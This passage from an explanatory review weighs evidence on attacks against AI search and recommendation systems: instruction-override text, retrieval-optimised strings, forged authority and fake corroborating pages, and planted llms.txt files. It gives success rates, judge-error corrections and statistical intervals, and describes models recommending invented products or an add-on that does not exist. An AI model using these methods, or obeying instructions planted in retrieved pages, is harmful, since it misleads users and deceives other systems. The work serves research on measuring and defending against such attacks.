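The target business reached first place in 62 of the 124 technique trials (50%), each of which allowed up to 20 tries. The 50% is a share of trials, not of queries, pages or users. Twelve trials (9.7%) succeeded on the first try, 32% within five tries and 41% within ten. If every trial had had an independent 9.7% chance on each try, 87% would have succeeded within 20 tries, rather than 50%.

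The 50% also combines two kinds of trial. The rate was 43.5% in trials of all 23 techniques and 68.8% in trials of the preselected eight, so the first figure better describes the full set. Success also depended on how the attacker phrased the edit. Among edits to the visible text, those that stated a claim or supplied a ready-made ranking reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, while those that gave the model a command did so in 2 of 12.

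Caville and colleagues then replayed each of the 62 winning edits in ten fresh sessions. The business came first in 80.5% of these replays on average. This rate is narrower than the 50% because it covers only edits that had already worked once. The researchers did not replay the final edits from the 62 failed trials. If those edits never worked, replaying the final edit from a randomly chosen technique trial would put the business first about 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.805).

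Luck also affects which edits are selected. An edit that works three times in ten has a good chance of succeeding at some point, and SIREN stops at the first success. When replayed, such an edit returns to its usual rate. All 62 edits had a 100% success rate at selection because only successful edits were selected. In the fresh sessions, the rate was 93.6% for edits aimed at Haiku and 58.3% for those aimed at Sonnet, and two edits never worked again. The replays are a fair test of how reliable the selected edits are with the same sources, but the overall replay rate of 80.5% is not the chance that SIREN works. The reliability of selected edits is still useful to know because a real attacker could also test pages in private and publish only those that work.

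### Judges and unresolved answers

A person, a model or a set of rules has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. In SIREN, the judge model reported 63 first places, and the researchers confirmed 62 of them with fixed text-matching rules and a manual check. Four of the 62 answers named the business as the top recommendation without putting it first in a numbered list. Excluding them lowers the success rate from 50% to 46.8%. The scoring makes little difference here, but in other cases it can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to fixed rules, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer instead of Haiku.

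The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its true positive rate), and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes (its false positive rate). The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge's error rates differ between the systems even though its overall accuracy does not. For the first system, the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes. For the second, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes.

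False positives do the most damage when success is rare. Suppose an attack truly works on 2% of queries, and the judge recognises 95% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures. The measured rate will be about 6.8%, and most of the recorded successes will be mistakes. Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Measuring the judge's error rates requires checking a sample of answers by hand, separately for each product and type of page. If the judge has the same error rates on the manipulated page and its neutral twin, the false positives cancel out when one success rate is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is then TPR − FPR times the true difference, or 90% of it in this example. The false positives don't cancel if manipulated pages produce odd answers that confuse the judge more often.

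Some answers are unresolved because the product returns an error or the scoring rule can't classify the wording. Leaving them out or counting them as failures means assuming how they would have turned out. Qian and colleagues instead calculate the rate twice, once with all unresolved answers as failures and once with all as successes. With the manipulated llms.txt files, 21 of 24 answers were known successes and one was unresolved, so the rate lies between 87.5% and 91.7%. With the benign files, there were no known successes and one unresolved answer, so the rate lies between 0% and 4.2%. The smallest possible difference is 87.5 minus 4.2 and the largest is 91.7 minus 0, so the manipulated files raised the rate by between 83.3 and 91.7 percentage points.

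The range is narrow here because few answers were unresolved. If 100 trials of a product produced 20 successes, 50 failures and 30 errors, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

### How much chance could change the result

These bounds leave out sampling error, the variation that comes from running a limited number of trials. The usual textbook interval for a percentage works badly for small samples and extreme rates. For 21 successes in 24 trials it runs from 74% to just over 100%, which is impossible, and for zero successes it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

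(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 21 successes in 24 trials, the interval is 69% to 96%.

Both intervals assume independent trials, and trials in AI search experiments seldom are. Fifty answers to the same question draw on much the same pages, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation *r*. It is 0 if answers on one topic are no more alike than answers on different topics, and 1 if all answers on a topic are the same. With *n* answers in total and *m* on each topic, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is roughly

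*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects 2,000 responses, 200 on each of 10 topics, and *r* is 0.1. By the formula, they count as 2,000 / 20.9, or about 96, independent responses. If the attack succeeded in 10% of the responses, the Wilson interval would be 8.8% to 11.4% for 2,000 independent responses, but it is 5.5% to 17.6% for 96. Collecting more responses on the same 10 topics would hardly narrow the interval, because they can never count as more than 100 independent responses. Spread over 50 topics, the 2,000 responses would count as about 408.

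SIREN's trials fall into groups in the same way, and Caville and colleagues warn against treating those within a group as independent. In the four combinations of query and model tested with all 23 techniques, the number of first places ranged from 6 to 18. In the four tested with eight techniques, it ranged from 3 to 8. The spread suggests an *r* of roughly 0.2, which would mean the 124 trials provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The interval around the 50% success rate then widens from 41–59% to about 34–66%. The wider interval still assumes that the eight combinations are a random sample of recommendation queries, but the researchers chose four queries and put each to two models from one company.

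## Whether the manipulated page reaches the model

SIREN's 50% success rate applies to pages that the answering model was certain to receive. In a product that searches the web, the retriever may miss the page or the reranker may drop it, and then its text has no effect. Experiments that include these steps have found that some attacks become much less successful, others become slightly less successful, and occasionally one becomes more successful.

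### Multiplying the steps

For a page that is already in the collection the system searches, the end-to-end success rate is the product of three rates:

Pr(success) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(kept by the reranker | retrieved) × Pr(acted on by the generator | kept)

The vertical bar means "given that". The steps don't have to be independent for the equation to hold, but the attack must have no other route to success. This condition is met in the pipeline of Yin and colleagues, where success means the generator names the target product among its three recommendations. On the open web, a false claim could also reach the answer through a second site that copied it, and the equation for the original page would not include that route.

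In one test, an attack called CORE-reason altered 200 product listings. The retriever returned 182 of them (91.0%), and the reranker kept 125 of those (68.7%). The generator then recommended 96 of the remaining 125 (76.8%), or 48.0% of all the altered listings.

In a second attack, instruction override, the retriever returned 101 of the 200 listings, the reranker kept 31, and the generator recommended 24. The generator therefore recommended 77.4% of the listings that reached it, which makes this attack look as strong as CORE-reason. But CORE-reason succeeds four times as often out of the original 200, so the success rate must be calculated from all 200 listings.

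The recommendation rate among listings that reach the generator can rise even as an attack succeeds less often. When Yin and colleagues guaranteed retrieval, 130 listings using instruction override reached the generator, which recommended 82 of them (63.1%). With real retrieval, the generator recommended 77.4% of the listings that reached it, but the number recommended fell to 24. The rate probably rose because real retrieval selected many listings that already fitted the query well.

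Qian and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep the original query-target pairs as the denominator at every step, and to report each step's pass rate next to the cumulative rate. The pass rates show where an attack fails. Instruction override loses half its listings at retrieval and more than two thirds of the rest at the reranker, while CORE-reason loses few before the reranker.

### Seven attacks on one pipeline

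Yin and colleagues used a public collection of Amazon product searches with human labels for how well each product fits each query. They kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products and drew 200 for each of two retrievers. The first, BM25, scores a listing by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The second, a dense retriever, turns queries and listings into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and looks for the listings whose vectors are closest to the query's.

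In each trial, the researchers altered one product's listing. Their main results are for products that ranked tenth, last in the reranker's list, before the attack. Only the top five go on to the generator, so the generator could not have recommended any of these products without the change.

The seven attacks fall into three families:

- Instruction override adds a fixed block of text that tells the model to treat the passage as the most relevant one.
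- In CORE-reason, CORE-review and TAP, a language model writes text to promote the product and revises it after seeing the resulting ranking. CORE-reason reads like buying advice and CORE-review like a customer's experience, while TAP tends to give orders.
- SRP, RAF and STS use the model's internal gradients to choose the added text. STS is the method behind Kumar and Lakkaraju's coffee-machine string.

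The researchers optimised the gradient-based attacks against Qwen3-8B, the model that served as both reranker and generator, so the test should have been as favourable to these attacks as possible.

The researchers ran each attack in two main versions. In the frozen version, the manipulated listing stayed tenth in a fixed list of ten, and the reranker chose five for the generator. In the full version, the listing had to be retrieved before it could reach the reranker. Both versions include the reranker, so the difference between their results shows the effect of real retrieval, including any change in the order in which the reranker reads the candidates. A separate test of list position sent all ten listings straight to the generator, with the manipulated one last. This design is closest to that of most earlier studies. The table's "generator only" column gives the results, averaged over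 the two retrievers' lists.

| Attack | Generator only | BM25, frozen | BM25, full | Dense, frozen | Dense, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 41.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 51.5% | 46.5% | 58.5% | 47.0% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 57.0% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
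| RAF | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| STS | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Average | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 24.0% |

Instruction override loses the most effectiveness under real retrieval, falling from 41.0% to 12.0% with BM25. The added text is the same for every product and unrelated to the query, so it dilutes the relevant part of the listing. All 200 products were in the retriever's top ten before the attack, but only about half were afterwards.

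TAP fails later, at the reranker. With BM25, the retriever returned 179 of TAP's 200 listings, but the reranker kept only 81. The generator recommended 79 of those 81, so TAP would appear to succeed almost every time in a test that measured only the generator's response.

CORE-reason does slightly better with real retrieval than without it, rising from 44.5% to 48.0% with BM25 and from 54.5% to 59.0% with the dense retriever. Yin and colleagues trace this to the example that guides its writing, which leads the model to repeat the user's query several times in the listing. The repetition gives BM25 more matching words and gives the dense retriever a text closer in meaning to the query. The effect on the dense retriever seems stronger. On the 55 queries that both samples shared, the dense retriever placed CORE-reason's listings about 2.2 ranks higher than BM25 did, and about 20 percentage points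 more of them reached the generator. No other attack showed a consistent difference between the retrievers.

The gains for CORE-reason are only seven and nine queries out of 200, which could be chance. But Yin and colleagues also attacked products that started in sixth place, the first that the reranker would normally drop. For these products, CORE-reason's rate rose from 57.0% to 63.5% with BM25 and from 55.0% to 75.5% with the dense retriever. The last increase is 41 queries, too many to attribute to chance.

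It is less clear how much the persuasive writing contributes. The experiment has no control text that repeats the query equally often in plain product copy, so some of CORE-reason's success may come from keyword stuffing.

The reranker filters listings, but it is also a language model that reads the same manipulated text, so an attack can influence it too. In a frozen test, adding the reranker raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 percentage points because it moved manipulated listings up the list. Cutting the list from ten listings to five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points.

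The order of the list also matters, and it affects the reranker and the generator in opposite ways. Yin and colleagues moved manipulated listings from sixth to tenth place in otherwise unchanged lists. For instruction override, the share of these listings that reached the reranker's top three rose from 49.2% to 83.8%. When the generator received the list directly, the manipulation's success rate fell from 27.2% to 21.5%. The frozen version of the main test always puts the listing tenth, which seems to be a good position for getting past the reranker. Part of the apparent loss from retrieval may therefore come from a change in the listing's position.

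### Do fixed-context tests overstate success?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier test designs "substantially overstate" how well these attacks work. Their own frozen test clearly overstates how well instruction override works, but the evidence for the general claim is weaker.

Real retrieval lowers the average success rate of the seven attacks from 28.5% to 21.4% with BM25 and from 31.5% to 24.0% with the dense retriever. Both rates drop by about a quarter, and nearly all of the BM25 drop comes from instruction override and TAP. For products that started sixth, the BM25 average falls only from 34.3% to 32.0%, and the dense average rises from 31.4% to 34.1%.

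The paper also says that gradient-based attacks largely collapse before they reach the generator. But in the frozen test they succeeded on at most 2.5% of queries, so their success rate had little room to fall. The reranker doesn't explain the low rate either, since without it they succeeded on 1.0% to 2.2%. Results for products that started sixth support the claim better. With the generator alone, the three attacks succeeded on 11.5% to 13.5% of those products, against 2.0% to 6.5% in the full pipeline. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the attacks, because a generator that sees all ten products will sometimes recommend the sixth without any manipulation.

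The "generator only" column best represents the earlier designs, which had neither retrieval nor a reranker. The average success rate is 21.9% in that column and 22.7% in the full pipeline, averaged over both retrievers. TAP's success rate falls by almost half in the full pipeline, while the rates for instruction override and both versions of CORE rise. So on these data, leaving out retrieval and reranking makes the measured rate too high for some attacks and too low for others, and it changes which attack looks most dangerous.

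The success rates originally reported for CORE were much higher. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reported that CORE's best kind of text moved a product to first place in 80.3% of trials, into the top three in 86.6% and into the top five in 91.4%. These are averages over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, with 200 products in each of 15 categories. For each product, the researchers collected ten results from Amazon's search, gave them to the model as text and tried to promote the last one. Without added text, the last product never reached the top five.

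Jin and colleagues ran a fixed-context test, although they describe the models as having search capabilities. They say they assume no control over retrieval and study only the step where the model combines the results. Their method also uses feedback from the model under test. It appends a draft to the listing, then revises the draft based on the new ranking until the ranking is close enough to the target or the limit on rounds is reached.

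Most of the gap between Jin and colleagues' 86.6% and the 46.5% to 59.0% that Yin and colleagues found must come from something other than retrieval and reranking, such as the models, the queries, the prompts or the number of revisions. Yin and colleagues also ran a generator-only test with nearly the same design as Jin and colleagues' experiment, with ten products, the target last and no reranker. In that test, the two versions of CORE moved the target into the top three only about 30% of the time.

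The two papers' results differ even more for STS. Jin and colleagues built the STS strings on a small Llama model and transferred them to the four commercial models. The strings got household products into the top three in 42% to 45% of trials. In Yin and colleagues' frozen test, where the strings came from the same model that was attacked, the figure was at most 2.0%. Retrieval can't explain the difference, because neither test required it.

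All of Yin and colleagues' results come from one model family and one collection of products. They chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable, so their reranker may have been easier to fool than a company's. Each listing contained only a title and bullet points, whereas a real shop can also use ratings, sales and brand reputation, which an attacker can't easily forge. A product may also rewrite the query or filter suspicious text, which could also affect the results. But these attacks mostly targeted the generator, and an attack designed for retrieval from the start might lose much less of its effectiveness at that stage.

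### Text written to be retrieved

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker. The attacker builds a malicious document from two parts, the instruction and a string of around ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that serves only to make the document resemble the query. An algorithm finds the string by submitting many candidates to the retriever's embedding model, the program that produces the vectors, and concentrating on those that bring the document closest to the query. The algorithm needs no access to the model's internals, and with OpenAI's embedding model it costs about $0.21 per query.

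The researchers tried this on 11 public collections, with 100 queries for each and one malicious document per query. The document never ranked in the top five results without the string, but with a ten-token string it did for 94.1% of queries on average, which is the 94% in Qian and colleagues' table of studies. The rate was at least 97.8% on eight collections. It was lowest, at 74.0%, on MS MARCO, the collection most like web search, which has 8.8 million web passages and queries from Bing users. With strings of about 15 tokens, the rates on MS MARCO and the other difficult collections typically exceeded 80%.

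The attack's success depended on competition from ordinary documents, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured competition as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best ordinary document. This similarity averaged about 0.64 on a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. These results support the suspicion that "novel topic" is only a proxy for a lack of competing pages. When reweighting a success rate for a real product, it would therefore be better to sort queries by how many good pages already answer them than by whether their topic is novel.

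Retrieval removed about a fifth of the manipulated documents in Yin and colleagues' study and almost none in Chang and colleagues', but the two studies started from different documents. Yin and colleagues altered genuine product listings that the retriever already ranked highly, and most of the attacks made the listings match the query less well. Chang and colleagues' document contained nothing relevant apart from the string, which they optimised for retrieval alone. Both results fit the same explanation, that text passes this step if it matches the query closely enough. CORE-reason's text does so even though the attack wasn't designed for that.

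Chang and colleagues' method needs information that someone attacking a commercial product may not have. The string has to suit the retriever's embedding model. Strings built with the smallest Qwen model they tested got documents into the top five only 10% of the time when the retriever used OpenAI's model. Strings built with OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user will ask. Rewording the queries lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 points on most collections, and the researchers recovered the loss by optimising for several wordings at once.

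The biggest gap in Chang and colleagues' study is that they did not test a reranker, or a retriever that combines vectors with word matching, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. Their 94.1% therefore estimates the first factor in the equation for one type of retriever. Yin and colleagues' reranker dropped more than two thirds of the instruction-override listings that BM25 returned, so the second factor can be small even when the first is close to one. Neither study shows what a reranker would do with a document that opens with Chang and colleagues' string.

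Chang and colleagues also argue that fixed-context tests can understate the risk. They built agents that search a user's emails, then planted one email to try to make the agents run a harmful program. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 4% of the time when the researchers guaranteed that the model would read the malicious text, and 26% of the time when the agent had to retrieve the email. In a system of several cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, the rate rose from 58% to as much as 80%.

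These comparisons are hard to interpret, because the retrieved emails also contained the optimised string and in some cases the user's question. Retrieval can't itself make a model more willing to obey a given text, so the increase must come from the extra wording, the surrounding emails or chance. There were only ten questions, with five runs of each. In the multi-agent system running on GPT-4o mini, the rate instead fell from 54% to 42% or 36%. The results do show that text added for retrieval can also change how the model responds, so researchers can't safely measure each factor on a different version of a page and then multiply the results.

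### Who can put a page into the collection

All these experiments begin with the manipulated page already in the collection. The full equation also includes, as a factor, the probability that the page gets there, which the researchers set to one.

PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, plants false evidence and gets it retrieved by putting the user's question in front of the false text. According to Qian and colleagues, the experiment used five malicious passages in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. That share is tiny, but the more important assumption is that the attacker can write to the collection at all, and this assumption is just as strong for a large collection as for a small one.

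Chang and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack, which puts the question in front of a false document, using one document per question and Llama 2 as the generator. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the retriever ranked the document in its top five 99% of the time, and the model gave the attacker's answer 58% of the time. A false document without the question reached the top five 56% of the time and succeeded 31% of the time. Dividing success by retrieval gives about 59% with the question and 55% without it, so almost all of the attack's advantage came from being retrieved more often. On a second set, HotpotQA, the retriever found both kinds of document every time, and the plain false document did as well as the attack (66% against 64%).

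Write access is a more realistic assumption for some systems than for others. A seller can edit its own listing, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who knows an address can send an email, so Chang and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for a mailbox. A company's internal documents are usually harder to access. Anyone can publish a web page, but that doesn't put it in a search index. Only live-web tests can measure how often products find new pages on their own.

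### Supplied to the model, but never requested

The gap between how a model uses a text and whether it receives the text is widest for llms.txt, the file that describes a website to AI systems. Qian and colleagues put the manipulated file into the context every time, and GPT-4.1 mini adopted the attacker's false target in 21 of 24 answers. The result therefore estimates only the last factor of the equation, the chance that the model adopts the target once the file is in its context. It is still striking, because the model had instructions to treat retrieved material as untrusted.

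Qian and colleagues also looked for evidence that AI tools read such files in practice. They cite a 2026 study by Borysenko, who gave 15 tools the address of a documentation page and checked the server's log to see what they fetched. Each tool was tested three times, and none requested llms.txt in any of the 45 trials. The search-marketing company Ahrefs examined about 137,000 domains that use its analytics. About 38,000 had the file, and 97% of those received no recorded request for it in May 2026. Google's documentation says that Google Search ignores the file for ranking and visibility.

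The true request rate could still be above zero. There were no requests in 45 trials, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 7.9% if the trials are independent. If the three trials of each tool always give the same result, there are effectively only 15 observations, and the interval extends to 20%. The tools were also not a random sample, and each was told exactly which page to read, so it had little need for a guide to the site. An open-ended task might lead to more requests.

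We also can't multiply the two results to get a success rate for a product, because one comes from a model that received the file directly and the other from a set of different tools. Together, though, they show that 21 in 24 is not the share of users who would get a false answer today. But a company could make its system fetch the file with a single software update, without changing the model. How the system passes the file to the model would then matter a great deal. When Qian and colleagues discarded the file's prose and gave the model only its approved links, they found no adoptions of the false target in 24 answers, with one answer unresolved. Because this removed the whole manipulation, the test is weak evidence about attacks that work through the links.

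## Whether a result survives a change of model, query or page

Once a manipulated page reaches the model, its effect still depends on the model, the user's query and how the page is written. Most experiments test only a few combinations. Some larger studies from 2025 and 2026 varied these factors systematically, and the size of an effect rarely stayed the same.

### The same pages, thirteen models

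*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* makes the widest comparison of models, testing 13 with a framework named SearchGEO. All 13 ran in the same scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and search tool. Each model received 44 questions that call for a recommendation, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. It answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 44 clean and 264 attacked cases per model. In every attacked case, manipulated pages replaced the top result or the top three results of the first search, so the success rates do not account for manipulated pages that a real search would fail to return. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended an invented product or service, even with a caveat such as advice to see a professional.

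The overall success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model recommended the invented product when the search results were clean, but those results never mentioned it. There was also no comparison run with a neutral mention of the product, so the results don't show how much the fake evidence added.

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Highest rate |
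|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash) |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax M2.7) |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| A forged authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

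The success rate also varied with the subject of the question. Averaged over all models and attacks, it was about 5% for finance, 7% for health, 19% for law and 22% for consumer IT. The paper concludes that the choice of model matters more than the attack or the subject, but its average success rates vary more across attacks (0.3% to 37.2%) than across models (0% to 31.4%).

The models rank in a fairly similar order on the three attacks that often work. The rank correlation between any two of these attacks is about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order varies more across domains. The rank correlation is 0.95 between health and law but only 0.54 between finance and consumer IT. For example, attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 18.2% of legal cases and 9.1% of consumer IT cases, while attacks on GPT-5.4 nano succeeded in 3.0% and 21.2%.

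Results changed much more when the queries moved to a more distant subject. GPT-5.4 mini was the second most robust model in the main test, where 2 of 264 attacks on it succeeded. The researchers then asked it which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and planted three agreeing pages about an add-on that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini gave the command to install it in all ten scenarios. In a comparison across three agent systems, it accepted the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, though it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten OpenClaw scenarios when there was no attack.

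Prior knowledge may explain the jump. The GPT models searched little in the main test, and the paper suggests that they rely on what they learned in training. They presumably learned a lot about password managers and diabetes supplements, but less about add-ons for a new agent. If so, GPT-5.4 mini's 0.8% holds only for familiar subjects.

### Are larger models safer?

In SearchGEO, larger models seemed to do better than smaller ones from the same company. Claude Sonnet did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0% against 12.5%), GPT-5.4 mini did better than nano, and the Pro models from DeepSeek and Google did better than the Flash models.

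A study of rerankers found roughly the opposite. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the shopping pipeline paper, repeated and extended a 2025 experiment. The researchers asked a model to rank passages by relevance, then added a command to a passage it had not put first. The attack succeeded if the model then put that passage first. One command told the model to name the passage as the most relevant, and another redefined relevance so that the passage would qualify. The results below are for choices between two passages, with the command at the end. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

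| Model | "Name this passage" | "Redefine relevance" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Flan-T5 XL, 3B | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. This fits Gemma better than Qwen, whose smallest model is among the easiest to attack. Attacks on the smallest Gemma model had low success rates, but that may be because it was bad at following any instruction. Even without an attack, it ranked passages worse than BM25, a word-matching method. Flan-T5 is a better example of robustness because it ranked well and still resisted attacks. It has an older encoder-decoder design, in which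 one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the output. But it couldn't produce a valid answer when asked to rank a whole list.

Attacks succeeded less often when the model ranked four passages than when it chose the best of two or four. When it chose the best of four, a command at the end of the passage often had a success rate 10 to 20 points higher than one at the start. With two passages, the position usually made little difference, although for Qwen3 32B, moving the second command to the start cut its success rate from 95.4% to 57.9%.

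The two studies probably found different effects of model size because they tested different attacks. The ranker attacks are explicit commands, and a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Most of the successful attacks in SearchGEO contain only false evidence and no command, and a more capable model may be better at rejecting such evidence. But the studies used different models and tasks, so neither shows that size itself is the cause. Knowing that a product uses a large model isn't enough to judge how vulnerable it is.

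Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a full ranking of 100 passages. When they put the command into every irrelevant passage, the average quality score fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below BM25's 0.51. To do this, an attacker would have to know which passages are irrelevant and control them all, conditions the researchers call unrealistic.

### Rewriting methods that did not carry over

The techniques of Aggarwal and colleagues change a page's style and content without adding commands. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested them in *C-SEO Bench* on more than 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku a fixed set of documents, rewrote one, and measured how many places earlier the answer cited it.

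None of the original techniques produced a significant gain in any domain. Adding quotations, the best technique in the earlier experiment, changed a page's place by between −0.19 and +0.06 on average with GPT-4o mini. Adding statistics moved pages down by about half a place for web questions and 0.8 of a place for debates. Of the 54 combinations of method and domain that Puerto and colleagues count, only three showed a significant gain. All three came from methods they had added: a rewrite that combines the earlier techniques, and a summary for the model at the top of the page. The largest gain was 0.36 of a place, and no method produced a significant gain on Claude.

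Individual pages can move even when the average is near zero. In the retail domain, the summary moved 26.2% of pages up and 12.8% down, and left 61.0% where they were. A seller who tried the summary on a single product could easily see an improvement and credit the method.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to a difference in the outcomes measured. The original experiment emphasised a page's share of the words in the answer, and a page can gain words without being cited earlier in the answer. This is plausible, but the models and documents differed too, so the difference in outcomes may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark doesn't test attacks that use commands or planted falsehoods, so it isn't evidence that those fail.

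Moving a page to first place in the model's input improved its ranking far more than rewriting it did. With GPT-4o mini, the gain from moving it ranged from 0.70 places for news to 2.77 for retail. However, the comparison favours position because the researchers could simply put a page first, while a site owner has to compete for that place in the search results.

The gains from rewriting also shrank as more of the competing pages adopted the same method. Part of this is simple arithmetic, because pages in a fixed list can't all move up. Suppose that a method helps a page overtake only those competitors that don't use it. If one adopter among *n* pages gains *g* places, then each of *k* adopters gains about

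*g* × (*n* − *k*) / (*n* − 1)

In a simplified model with ten pages and invented numbers, a lone adopter gains 0.36, five adopters gain 0.20 each, and ten gain nothing. Puerto and colleagues observed the same steady decline. Most experiments rewrite a single page, so they measure the benefit before anyone else has copied the method. Vendors now sell GEO to many companies, so those experiments may no longer reflect the market.

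Manipulated pages can also strengthen one another when they all promote the same product, as they did in SearchGEO. The attack on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same page had almost no effect. Extra pages therefore help an attacker who controls them all, but they hurt a seller when rivals publish them.

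### Source order and citations

Observational data can overstate how much a page's position in search results affects whether an AI cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 research 129 everyday questions with a search tool and recorded what it cited. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. But search engines try to put the best pages first, so much of this gap could be due to page quality rather than position.

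To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages from the same search that both supported the same fact. They swapped the pages' positions, kept the rest of the recorded search fixed, and had the model write its answer again. A page was 7.9 points more likely to be cited when it was the higher of the two (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 new pairs, the estimated effect was exactly zero (interval −5.4 to 5.4). These results can't show how much of the raw gap of 42.3 points is due to position and how much to quality, because many swaps moved a page by fewer than four places and the pairs were not typical search results. They are still a good reason not to treat the raw gap as the effect of position.

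Puerto and colleagues moved pages to different positions, so differences in page quality can't explain the large effect they found. The outcome they measured may explain it. They looked at the order of citations in an answer, while Selvam and Ghosh looked at whether the answer cited a page at all. A model could cite pages in the order it received them without ignoring the later ones. Puerto and colleagues also used an older, smaller model. SearchGEO found no significant effect of position either, but with only about 44 cases per position, it could have missed a moderate one.

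Selvam and Ghosh also compared a plain-prose page with a version of the same page that had headings and lists. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer, but it was not clearly more likely to be cited at all.

### Which findings carried over

The direction of an effect was most consistent when the pages supplied false evidence. Twelve of the 13 models in SearchGEO endorsed the attacker's product at least twice. The effect of stylistic rewriting varied even in direction between domains and models.

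False corroboration also worked in a test with different pages and mostly different models. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports on 5,525 runs by the security firm Lasso, which built a recipe website falsely claiming that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease. Of 24 techniques, surrounding the site with fake editorial articles worked best, and Llama 4 Maverick then promoted the claim in 92% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted in Lasso's test, although 12.5% of SearchGEO's attacks on it succeeded. These results may not conflict, because only 3.0% of SearchGEO's attacks on it succeeded on health questions. On consumer IT questions 28.8% succeeded, so anyone who saw only the health results would have underestimated how often attacks succeed on that topic.

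The order of models from most to least vulnerable can also hold across text collections when the task and attack stay the same. For the ranker attacks, the average success rate against a model on general web passages correlated at 0.97 with the rate on four specialised collections covering biomedicine, arguments, fact-checking and entities. But a model that is among the most robust on one type of question can lose that position on another, as GPT-5.4 mini did.

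The sizes of effects were the least stable part of the results, and they sometimes changed even when researchers meant to keep everything the same. When Yin and colleagues repeated the 2025 ranker experiment with the same models, most rates were within a few percentage points of the originals. But for Qwen3 8B, the success rate of the "redefine relevance" command fell from 26.8% to 8.0% with two passages and rose from 61.7% to 83.8% when the model chose among four. They suspect subtle differences in the computing environment. Answers also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 answer again from identical input, 15% of its decisions on whether to cite the target page changed.

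### When the product is not in the sample

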